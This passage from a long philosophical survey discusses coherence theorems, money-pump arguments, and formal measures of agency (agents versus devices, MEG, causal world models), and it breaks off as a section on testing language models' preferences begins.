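Thornley's essay reviews the theorems people usually cite. Unlike the representation theorems, Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Cox's theorem also restricts only beliefs. It shows that degrees of belief behave like probabilities if they meet certain conditions. Wald's theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated decision rules, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

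In the comments, Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing arguments for transitivity and completeness. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each trade. For completeness, if the agent could not compare two things, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him build a circle of trades, reasoning that an agent without a preference would not object. He claimed that these two money pumps, together with Wald's theorem, amounted to a coherence theorem.

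Thornley's policy is an answer to the second pump, the dealer's. An agent can object to a swap that would leave it worse off than it could have been, even if it doesn't prefer what it has. The first pump shows only that preferences should not run in a circle. Someone who prefers post 1 to post 2 and post 2 to post 3, but has a gap between post 1 and post 3, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

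Another commenter tried to money-pump this person as well. She first chooses between posts 1 and 3. If she takes post 3, the commenter offers her post 2 for a penny and then post 1 for another, so she ends up with post 1 and two pennies fewer. Thornley replied that if she knows about these offers, she will see that taking post 3 leads to post 1 minus two pennies, so she will take post 1 straight away. The commenter then pointed out that she would even pay a penny to take post 1 straight away, although taking post 3 would only have given her more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it is not a dominated strategy, because she never settles for something worse than an option she could have had. He has since become less sure that we should assume advanced AI systems will know in advance what trades they will face. Without that assumption, the money pump for transitivity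 may work.

Wald's theorem starts from losses that are already numbers, and nobody can assign them to the collector's options. If the egg and the album had equal numbers, the egg minus a dollar would have a lower number than the album, so she would prefer the album to it, which she doesn't. Yudkowsky replied that one could equally exempt a rock from the theorem, because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful system that steers the future, is never dominated, and still can't be seen as a maximiser. Thornley answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent as powerful as you like could have the collector's pattern of preferences.

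A third commenter gave the example of an agent that wants more apples and more bananas but has no rate of exchange between them. It always accepts a basket with more of one fruit and no less of the other, and it never accepts a basket that is worse in this sense than one it has turned down. It wastes nothing, yet no single utility function describes its preferences. The commenter asked how a maximiser would beat such an agent if both became much more intelligent. The theorems do not show how, so anyone who expects the maximiser to win needs another argument.

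Many of Thornley's critics objected mainly to the title. One compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Another preferred Yudkowsky's looser description, on which a coherence theorem shows that if you are not harming yourself in some particular way, we can see you as coherent in some particular respect. Thornley did not mind how others used the name, but insisted that on any reading, the theorems either do not exist or do not support the argument about AI. Many theorems fit the looser description, including Wald's, but none of them proves the first step.

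Wentworth had earlier argued that critics who attack the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem have the wrong target, since it takes probabilities as given. He regarded Wald's and Savage's theorems as the primary coherence theorems because they derive probabilities. His summary of their general claim was that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or throws away resources, which Thornley cites as an example of the mistake. But Wentworth also listed problems with the known theorems. They assume there are resources the system wants, and idealised financial markets waste no resources yet don't behave like a single maximiser. He suspected that the real coherence theorem was still undiscovered.

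### Should an agent fill its gaps?

A market can have gaps because each of its many traders can refuse a trade. Wentworth concluded in 2019 that such a system need not be doing anything wrong. He changed his mind after discussions with the AI researcher Nate Soares, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and David Lorell argued that such a system can do better by its own preferences if it fills the gaps.

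Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and give each topping the following utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. John therefore blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

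Suppose that on half the evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If they refuse every offer, John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If each agrees to stop blocking the swap he dislikes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their preferences are complete.

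The same deal can leave one of them worse off when one kind of offer is more common. If John and David start with anchovy on three-quarters of evenings, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell propose filling the gaps at random. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the pair eat anchovy exactly as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the remaining evenings. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. The collector also meets this condition.

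But John and David do badly only because they consider each offer on its own. Thornley replied that an agent that looked ahead would accept anchovy whenever it knew pepperoni would follow, and so get the improvement without filling any gap. An agent that can't look ahead won't notice what it has missed, so it has no reason of its own to change.

Filling a gap may not even help a shortsighted agent. Suppose it chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved B. The probability that it misses an improvement is

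$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is. Always choosing A, or always choosing B, helps only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign the contract. They suggest that this fits a system whose preferences are shaped beforehand by its designer or its training. The argument then becomes a prediction about what training will produce, much like Yudkowsky's argument from training. It gives some reason to expect fewer gaps in situations that come up often in training, but little reason to expect no gaps at all.

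Gaps create another difficulty, one that doesn't require a series of trades. Suppose the collector judges things by beauty and by sentimental value. The egg scores 4 for beauty and 0 for sentiment, the album scores 0 and 4, and a locket scores 1 on each. She prefers one thing to another only if it does better on both scales, so she has no preference between the locket and the egg, or between the locket and the album. But a coin toss between the egg and the album averages 2 on each scale. If she goes by averages, she prefers the toss to the locket, even though she prefers neither possible prize to the locket.

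A principle called Negative Dominance forbids this. Under this principle, you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore has to give up one or the other. That is a real drawback if you find both convincing, but it isn't a sure loss.

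### The switch and the resolute chooser

People who make the Allais choices violate independence, and Yudkowsky's switch is a pump aimed at them. They pay a penny to flip it before the coin toss, and another to flip it back if they get to play. There are three plans to compare:

| Plan | If the toss goes against you | If you get to play |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | Nothing | $1 million |
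| Flip it once | Lose a penny | 90% chance of $5 million, minus a penny |
| Flip it and flip it back | Lose a penny | $1 million, minus two pennies |

Flipping the switch twice is worse than leaving it alone, however the coin lands. Before the toss, someone with Allais preferences likes the plan of flipping it once best, and that plan does not guarantee a worse result than leaving the switch alone.

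Such a person's choices depend on how they plan. A *naive* chooser picks the best-looking plan at each moment, and so pays both pennies. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that they will want to flip the switch back, so they leave it alone and lose nothing. But if someone offers, for one more penny, to glue the switch in place after the first flip, the sophisticated chooser accepts and gets a 45% chance of $5 million for two pennies. They could have had the same chance for one penny by flipping the switch and leaving it. Whether this counts as a dominated strategy depends on whether a plan is available to someone who knows they would abandon it.

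In 1990, Edward McClennen introduced the idea of a *resolute* chooser, who picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. A resolute chooser flips the switch once and leaves it alone, so they need no glue. As Petersen points out, a resolute agent by construction never carries out a plan that was inferior from an earlier point of view. AI researchers call a similar idea "updatelessness".

Resolve is harder here than it is for the collector, who remembers what she gave up but never has to choose something she likes less. The resolute chooser has to leave the switch alone after the toss even though, considering only what can still happen, they would rather have the certain million. Gustafsson argues in his book that doing so isn't rational. But a person can reasonably care about carrying out a plan that they made with full information and that no new fact has undermined. The favourable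 toss doesn't undermine it, because the plan already allowed for that result. So the pump gives people with Allais preferences a reason either to change those preferences or to get better at sticking to plans, but it doesn't settle which.

### What is immunity worth?

Even if we accept all of Gustafsson's money pumps, the case for expected utility is incomplete. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small the risk. This may seem excessive, but each payment lowers the agent's risk of disaster, so the agent has no guaranteed loss.

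Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the money pump argument for completeness, and suspects that it succeeds for his purpose of modelling how AI systems behave. He mainly doubts the second step of the argument, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Developers and competition will presumably push systems towards competence, but whether this removes every exploitable preference depends on how hard those preferences are to remove and how much harm they do.

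Immunity to money pumps is a smaller benefit than it looks. To run a money pump on you, someone has to know your preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to make the trades. If your preferences about a rare mineral are circular, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. People also have easier ways to exploit each other. Fraudsters lie, investors use better information, and states threaten force. These methods also work on coherent victims, so an AI system that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to them.

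Some successful institutions are exploitable in principle. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. In democracies, one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Both succeed under heavy competition, so either the danger of exploitation is slight or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

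Removing incoherence also has costs:

- Time spent on making a system's preferences orderly could go towards something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets.
- Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if a system distinguishes possible states of the world finely enough. A coarser picture makes the calculation manageable, but leaves out detail that may matter.
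- A system that designs its own successor may dislike the result. Suppose Mr. S. trains a deputy who ranks the full professorship first, the associate post second and the assistant post last. The deputy would pay to exchange the assistant post for the full professorship, but Mr. S. prefers the assistant post of the two, so from his point of view the deputy is paying to make things worse.

More intelligence may not make an agent more coherent either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because people notice more differences and have preferences about more of them, so they have more preferences to keep consistent.

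Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. An AI system could then be reasonably safe from exploitation without being a maximiser, by behaving coherently where exploitation is likely and tolerating some incoherence elsewhere. He still expects some pressure towards coherence, particularly in situations the system often faces. He also notes that someone who obtained an AI system's source code might find exploitable preferences that nobody could find in a person, which would make immunity more valuable.

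The same reasoning applies to people. If Mr. S. will probably never meet anyone who offers him a series of swaps, the danger of losing $75 gives him very little reason to rearrange his preferences, and at most a reason to be careful about trading with the department head.

### By which preference is it a loss?

Grace has raised the more basic question of whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. After three swaps, Mr. S. is back in his original post and $75 poorer. He counts this as a loss because he prefers having the money. But he considered each swap an improvement worth more than $25, so if he trusts those three preferences, he gained at every step. Telling him to reform assumes that his preference for money should overrule the others.

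Grace also argued that a small incoherence can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would trade $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1. They could lose any amount of money by repeating these trades, or gain any amount by reversing them, without minding any of the trades. In effect, they are indifferent between having more money and having less. If they also value a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples to them. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. No change in this person's holdings would clearly be a loss to them, so they could not appeal to losses as a reason to become coherent.

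The comparison with logic depends on linking the indifferences, and an incoherent person need not accept the links. They may accept each exchange on its own but object when they see that the two together cost them a dollar. Grace herself notes that slightly incoherent people do not consider themselves indifferent between everything, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. She was unsure whether incoherence could stay confined to one part of an agent's preferences. Mr. S.'s case suggests that it can, since his circular preferences cover three posts and he has no doubt that more money is better than less.

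So Mr. S. does have a standard by which the $75 is a loss, and the collector has one by which A− is worse than A. These standards give them a reason to avoid ending up worse off. The collector can do that by remembering what she turned down, without deciding how much the album is worth. Mr. S. can do it by refusing any swap that would complete the circle, though he must then sometimes keep a post when he would prefer another. Changing his preferences has a drawback too. As one of Thornley's readers observed, changing your preferences to fit an axiom means giving up something you care about, and that can be worse than being money-pumped. If Mr. S. would lose $75 once, but would mind for years if he gave up any of his three preferences, he has more reason to accept the loss.

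## 2018 to 2026: tests that make agency a matter of degree

We can fit a utility function to the behaviour of anything, including a rock, so a test for agency has to require more than that. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several such tests. Some compare how well different explanations predict what a system does. Others change the system's surroundings and check whether it adapts. The tests give different results for a thermostat because they measure different things.

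### A goal or a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They call something a device if we describe it by a rule that leads straight from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". They call it an agent if we describe it by a goal and work out from the goal what it will do. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent descriptions we are considering, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device descriptions. If we begin by thinking that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes's rule gives

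$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

We can try this on the jackdaw that made eight choices between two dishes. The hypothesis that it wants worms predicted seven of the choices, and the rule "open the dish she last touched" predicted five. Neither is perfect, so suppose that each comes with an unknown error rate $\varepsilon$, and that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probabilities of the eight choices are then

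$$M_g=\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^7\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{72},\qquad M_d=\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^5\varepsilon^3\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{504}.$$

The first is seven times the second, so the probability that the jackdaw is an agent is 7/8.

This answer depends on which devices we consider. The mechanism that sends a hungry bird to the last visible worm makes the same eight predictions as the worm hypothesis. If we divide the device's share equally between the two rules, $M_d$ rises to 1/126 and the probability of an agent falls to 7/11, or about 64%. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving longer descriptions less weight, so the result depends partly on whether the goal or the mechanism takes longer to state.

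They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room close to the set temperature". They contrast it with the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well just by reacting to the position on the board, without looking ahead. But a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

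Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Under the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, and under the device descriptions, its next move depended on its last move and on what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times more probable under the device descriptions. The method gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

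An agent does not have to be efficient to pass the test. One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the calculation still strongly favoured an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. An agent also does not have to keep the same goal. Another triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before it got there. The device descriptions scored higher than any description with a single goal, but a description that allowed occasional changes of goal scored much higher still. Passing this test is therefore a much weaker condition than satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

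### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that if a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, a method that looks only at actual behaviour could mistake it for an agent whose goal is to stop the water. The paper adds that such a method has little to work with when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no description of the choice would be much shorter than the choice itself.

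"Discovering Agents" (2022) proposes counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

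Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that we usually put the cheese on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. In either case, left becomes the better choice. A real mouse would probably switch, but a clockwork mouse would keep going right.

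The same method can show what the mouse cares about. If it stops adapting to the ice once we give it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Levine applies this kind of test to the thermostat by connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the machine on, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat does not adapt, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues had reached the same conclusion using the example of a heater that cools the room. But they count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy no longer changes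 once training is over.

How many agents we find in a system can also depend on how much detail we include when we describe it. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward those actions will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals in a full description of such a program, and one agent in a less detailed description. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

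Their definition of an agent doesn't mention expected utility, but the proof that their method finds exactly the right agents assumes that every agent maximises it, whatever changes we make, and always breaks ties in the same way. Mr. S. meets the definition, since he would choose a different post if the department head rearranged the salaries, but the proof doesn't cover him because his preferences run in a circle. Under this definition an incoherent agent is still an agent, though coherence makes agents easier to find. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the same idea, and notes that AI researchers generally require less of an agent than people who study human behaviour do.

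### How much a goal helps us predict

Suppose an engineer improves the thermostat so that it checks, ten minutes after switching, whether the room has moved closer to the set temperature. If it hasn't, the thermostat reverses its rule, so it would cope with the air conditioner. We could say that it adapts its policy or that it has been following one longer policy all along. Kenton and colleagues' test gives a result only after we decide which parts of the situation count as "mechanisms", like the slipperiness of the ice, and which count as ordinary events.

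In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object to the earlier test by showing that the same situation can be drawn with or without mechanisms, and that the test finds an agent only when they are included. They also think a yes-or-no answer fits badly with Dennett's view, which inspired both papers, because agency is a matter of degree on that view.

Their own measure is maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a goal, in the form of a utility function $U$, and asks how well the hypothesis that the system pursues this goal predicts its choices. Systems can pursue goals badly, so the hypothesis has to cover every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision, this policy chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

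$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the policy chooses at random, and the higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably it picks the best option. The score is the predictive advantage over guessing, using the best value of $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi_\beta(D\mid s_D)-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

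Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $s_D$ is its situation at decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has. For a series of decisions, $\pi_\beta$ also takes later steps into account.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of this prediction is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2$, or −0.50. Guessing at even odds gives $\ln\frac12$, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its choices cannot affect.

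MEG avoids the problem of the twitching robot because we can leave the system's own actions out of the goal. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. But if we count only where things in the room end up, a robot that just twitches will score little or nothing unless its twitches have some regular effect. Someone therefore has to choose which outcomes count, and if a system pursues something that we did not think to include, its score will be too low.

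Suppose the thermostat's goal is a temperature close to 20 degrees, and it always makes the better of its two choices, on or off. Under the formula, it scores 0.69 per decision, which is the maximum for two options and the same as for the perfect mouse. If we connect it to the air conditioner, it makes the worse choice every time but still scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of result, since always doing the worst thing is as unlikely to be an accident as always doing the best. They add that one could give such systems negative scores. A chess program with thirty legal moves can score up to $\ln30$, or about 3.4, for one move, partly because it has more options than the thermostat. A rock that can do only one thing scores $\ln1$, which is 0.

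MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off the cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one extra square up. When they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 60%, the program's score for the actual goal fell from 2.4 to 0.04.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. Its score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although the program performed no worse. More policies do well when the goal is easier, so success is weaker evidence that the program was aiming at it. When the researchers searched for whichever utility function predicted the behaviour best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as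 if only those were its goal. MEG therefore measures how much evidence of a goal we have, not how strongly a system pursues it, and a system may strongly pursue an easy goal while leaving little evidence of it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not ask which goal a policy serves. They compare how likely we would be to get the policy in two different ways:

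$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{nearly optimal for a randomly chosen reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{chosen at random})}.$$

In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, policies that stayed put tended to score low, and policies that could reach more states tended to score high. The rock would therefore score low, but so could a creature that strongly wanted to stay where it was, because few randomly chosen rewards favour staying put in every state.

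### Do the parts behave like beliefs?

All these measures treat the system as a black box. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) instead check whether a system's internal workings are consistent with having beliefs and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. For a given POMDP, a machine passes the test if its internal states can stand for beliefs about what it cannot see, these states change with new information as beliefs should, and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. The result is yes or no, and the interpretation does not have to improve predictions.

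A thermostat would probably pass the test if the problem were simple enough. One setting of its switch could stand for the belief that the room is cold and the other for the belief that it is warm, and each new reading would replace the old belief. But passing is too easy if we can choose any problem, because every action is optimal when all outcomes are equally good. We need to limit which problems count, much as Lewis needed to limit which beliefs and desires were eligible. Biehl and Virgo do not claim that all agents are rational, or that they all have beliefs and goals, so failing the test doesn't show that something isn't an agent. Virgo has continued this work in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which extends the attribution of goals and beliefs to processes that involve chance, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

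### What an agent has to know to keep succeeding

To cope with every rewiring, a thermostat would have to keep track of what each part of the system does. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In their theorem, an agent makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. We test the agent under many *interventions*. Each one fixes or alters some variable in the environment, or hides something the agent could otherwise observe, and we tell the agent which intervention is in force. Its *regret* is the difference between its expected utility and the highest it could have achieved under that intervention. For almost all decision problems that meet certain regularity conditions, the theorem says:

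- If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every intervention, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The error shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does.
- If its regret is always zero, its choices determine exactly which of these variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which works better. When the condition is present, treatment A cures $a$ more patients in a hundred than B does. When it is absent, B cures $b$ more than A. We arrange for a proportion $\alpha$ of the patients to have the condition, tell the doctor, and slowly increase $\alpha$. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible will switch from B to A when

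$$\alpha a=(1-\alpha)b.$$

If the switch comes at $\alpha=0.25$, then $a$ is three times $b$. We learn this about the treatments by watching the doctor, without seeing any patient recover. With enough interventions of this kind, we can work out the whole model.

Levine points out limits to the theorem. It applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that its utility depends on, so it doesn't cover planning through long chains of consequences. We also have to know what the agent wants. If we know neither its goal nor its model of the world, its behaviour fits many combinations of the two, as with the two walkers who take an umbrella for different reasons. Finally, the theorem shows that we can construct a causal model from the agent's choices. It doesn't show whether the agent contains that model in any recognisable form, or where, although Richens and Everitt write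 that the agent must have *learned* one.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent can handle a wide enough range of goals, each a chain of $n$ smaller goals, we can work out from its policy how its actions change the environment, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This holds even for agents that usually fail. An agent that looks only one step ahead can do its task perfectly without knowing how its actions change the environment.

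The same paper compares these results with Savage's theorem, which also derives a picture of the world from choices. Savage requires only that preferences be consistent, so the beliefs he derives can be completely wrong. For example, a doctor with consistent preferences may be convinced that a useless treatment works. Richens and Everitt require the agent to succeed under every intervention, so the model they derive must be approximately true. If an agent meets this condition, we can therefore learn more about it from their theorem than from a coherence theorem, but the condition is much harder to meet. The plain thermostat fails at the first rewiring, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

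### Relative to what?

Several of these tests depended on choices we had to make first: whether the thermostat's designers were part of the system, which rules to compare with the goal, and which outcomes to count. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that we can only measure it relative to a frame of reference. Each of the properties that Barandiaran and others consider essential to agency, they argue, also depends on the frame. On this view, we can't say whether a thermostat is an agent without specifying a frame, just as we can't say whether a passenger on a train is moving without specifying relative to what.

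Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this would make agency a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of the system. But a fact can depend on a perspective and still be objective. The passenger's speed relative to the platform is an objective fact, even though it differs from their speed relative to the train. Likewise, once we leave out the designers, it is an objective fact that the thermostat doesn't adapt to the air conditioner.

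But we have no rule for converting a MEG score for one set of outcomes into a score for another, or for comparing either score with a probability from Orseau and colleagues' method. Physicists can convert speeds from one frame to another, so observers in different frames can agree about them. Without such a rule for agency, two people who use different frames may have nothing to agree about.

### A minimum, with degrees above it

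Kagan and colleagues want a test that depends only on how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory, but their rules stay the same.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done before.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though some of them may not be. They put ordinary on-off thermostats in Class I and some other thermostats in Class II. Putting on-off thermostats in Class I is doubtful, because they also say that we can work out a Class I system's input from its output, and we can't tell from a heater that is on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17. In either class, a thermostat isn't an agent by their test, and neither is a trained network like AlphaGo's if its weights no longer change.

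Other tests set a minimum and allow for degrees above it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) requires an AI agent to have a measurable effect on its environment, to pursue goals through several planned steps, and to keep track of the environment's state from one interaction to the next. A plain thermostat meets only the first requirement. Systems that meet all three can differ in how well they interact with their environment, how complex their goals are, how consistently they operate over time, how much they learn, and how independent they are. Bent rates a robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate for consistency over time and independence, but at the lowest level for the other three.

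*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects separate measurements for each of these features. If there is no agreed way to combine them, some systems can't be ranked against each other. One robot may learn quickly but need constant help, while another works alone for months and learns nothing. Neither is more of an agent than the other, and a small improvement to one need not change that. So agency can come in degrees without a single scale, just as the collector can prefer some things to others without being able to rank the egg and the album.

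In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) says an agent must have perception, intent, constraints on what it may do, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters at the moment. A system that lacks any of these isn't an agent, and one that has them all is more of an agent the more fully each is present. The thermostat has a sensor, feedback and perhaps an intent, but it has nothing to weigh because it has only one aim.

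The proposals therefore grade different things:

| Proposal | What comes in degrees | A plain thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | How probable it is that a goal explains the behaviour | About as likely to be an agent as a device |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nothing | Not an agent by itself |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How much a goal improves our predictions | The highest possible score for a choice between two options |
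| Biehl and Virgo | Nothing, once we have chosen a problem | Probably passes for a simple problem |
| Kagan and colleagues | How far the system's rules depend on its own past, in three classes | Below the minimum |
| Bent | Five features, for systems above the minimum | Below the minimum |
| Ferreira | How fully each of five elements is present | Probably below the minimum |

### Is there a boundary?

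A yes-or-no test of agency need not conflict with a graded measure. We can ask whether a system adapts at all to changes in the effects of its actions, and also how wide a range of changes it adapts to. The thermostat that reverses its rule can cope with one kind of change, a dog with many, and a person with many more, especially if someone explains the change to them.

A line between agents and other systems would have practical uses. Bent points out that researchers now use "agent" for systems so different that tests designed for one are of little use for another, and that lawmakers may end up relying on an incomplete definition. But a useful line may not match any natural division.

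The tests proposed so far put the boundary of agency in different places. If agency had a natural boundary, as water does at its boiling point, where many of its properties change together, we would expect a system to start passing the different tests at about the same point. Orseau and colleagues consider AlphaGo's network strongly agent-like, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it would not adapt if someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less territory won. The plain thermostat gets the maximum score on one measure and falls below the minimum on others. If Dennett's thermostat were improved step by step, it would cross these lines at different stages. This doesn't prove that no natural boundary exists, since some of the tests may be bad. But it suggests that the existing lines are conventions, and that we should say which test we are using when we call something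 an agent.

Levine also thinks that agency comes in degrees, with thermostats, chess programs and people at different points, but asks what it is that increases. Until someone can answer that, researchers can at least measure how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. On one set of software tasks, the length at which systems succeed about half the time grew from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. This measure is useful, but it tracks skill as well as agency, since a person who can't program would fail these tasks without being any less an agent.

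### Does a score tell anyone what to do?

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time could get more by going every time. It should do so if it wants cheese, but that advice comes from the goal we have attributed to the mouse, not from the score. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, so a rule to raise one's score would not determine which way the mouse should go.

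The standard of success also changes with the goal. The triangle that took 66 steps to the blue balloon wasted 30 of them if its goal was to get there quickly, but perhaps none if its goal was to see more of the maze on the way. We attribute whichever goal explains the behaviour best, then judge the behaviour by that goal. This is reasonable when the goal also explains a lot of other behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent is obliged to meet that standard.

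Ferreira's account does contain obligations. An assistant that acts for someone has a mandate defining what it may do, and it can exceed that mandate by interrupting or by reading messages without permission. But these obligations come from the person who gave the mandate. An agent that acts for nobody has no mandate, and Ferreira makes its owner responsible for it.

Constitutivists could object that all these tests measure the wrong thing, and that perhaps a real agent is one that holds *itself* to a standard and tries to correct its failures. We could test for that too, but the test would have to be demanding. The improved thermostat compares the room with its setting, detects that it has made things worse, and changes what it does, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was obliged to.

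## 2024 to 2026: are language models coherent enough to count?

A language model is a program that produces text. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions as an assistant. Unlike a thermostat, it will usually answer if we ask whether it would rather have a kayak or a horse. Researchers can therefore test it for circular preferences much as Davidson tested his subjects, but with far more questions.

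### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told the models to reply with only "A" or "B". A model's answer can vary between attempts, so they generally asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

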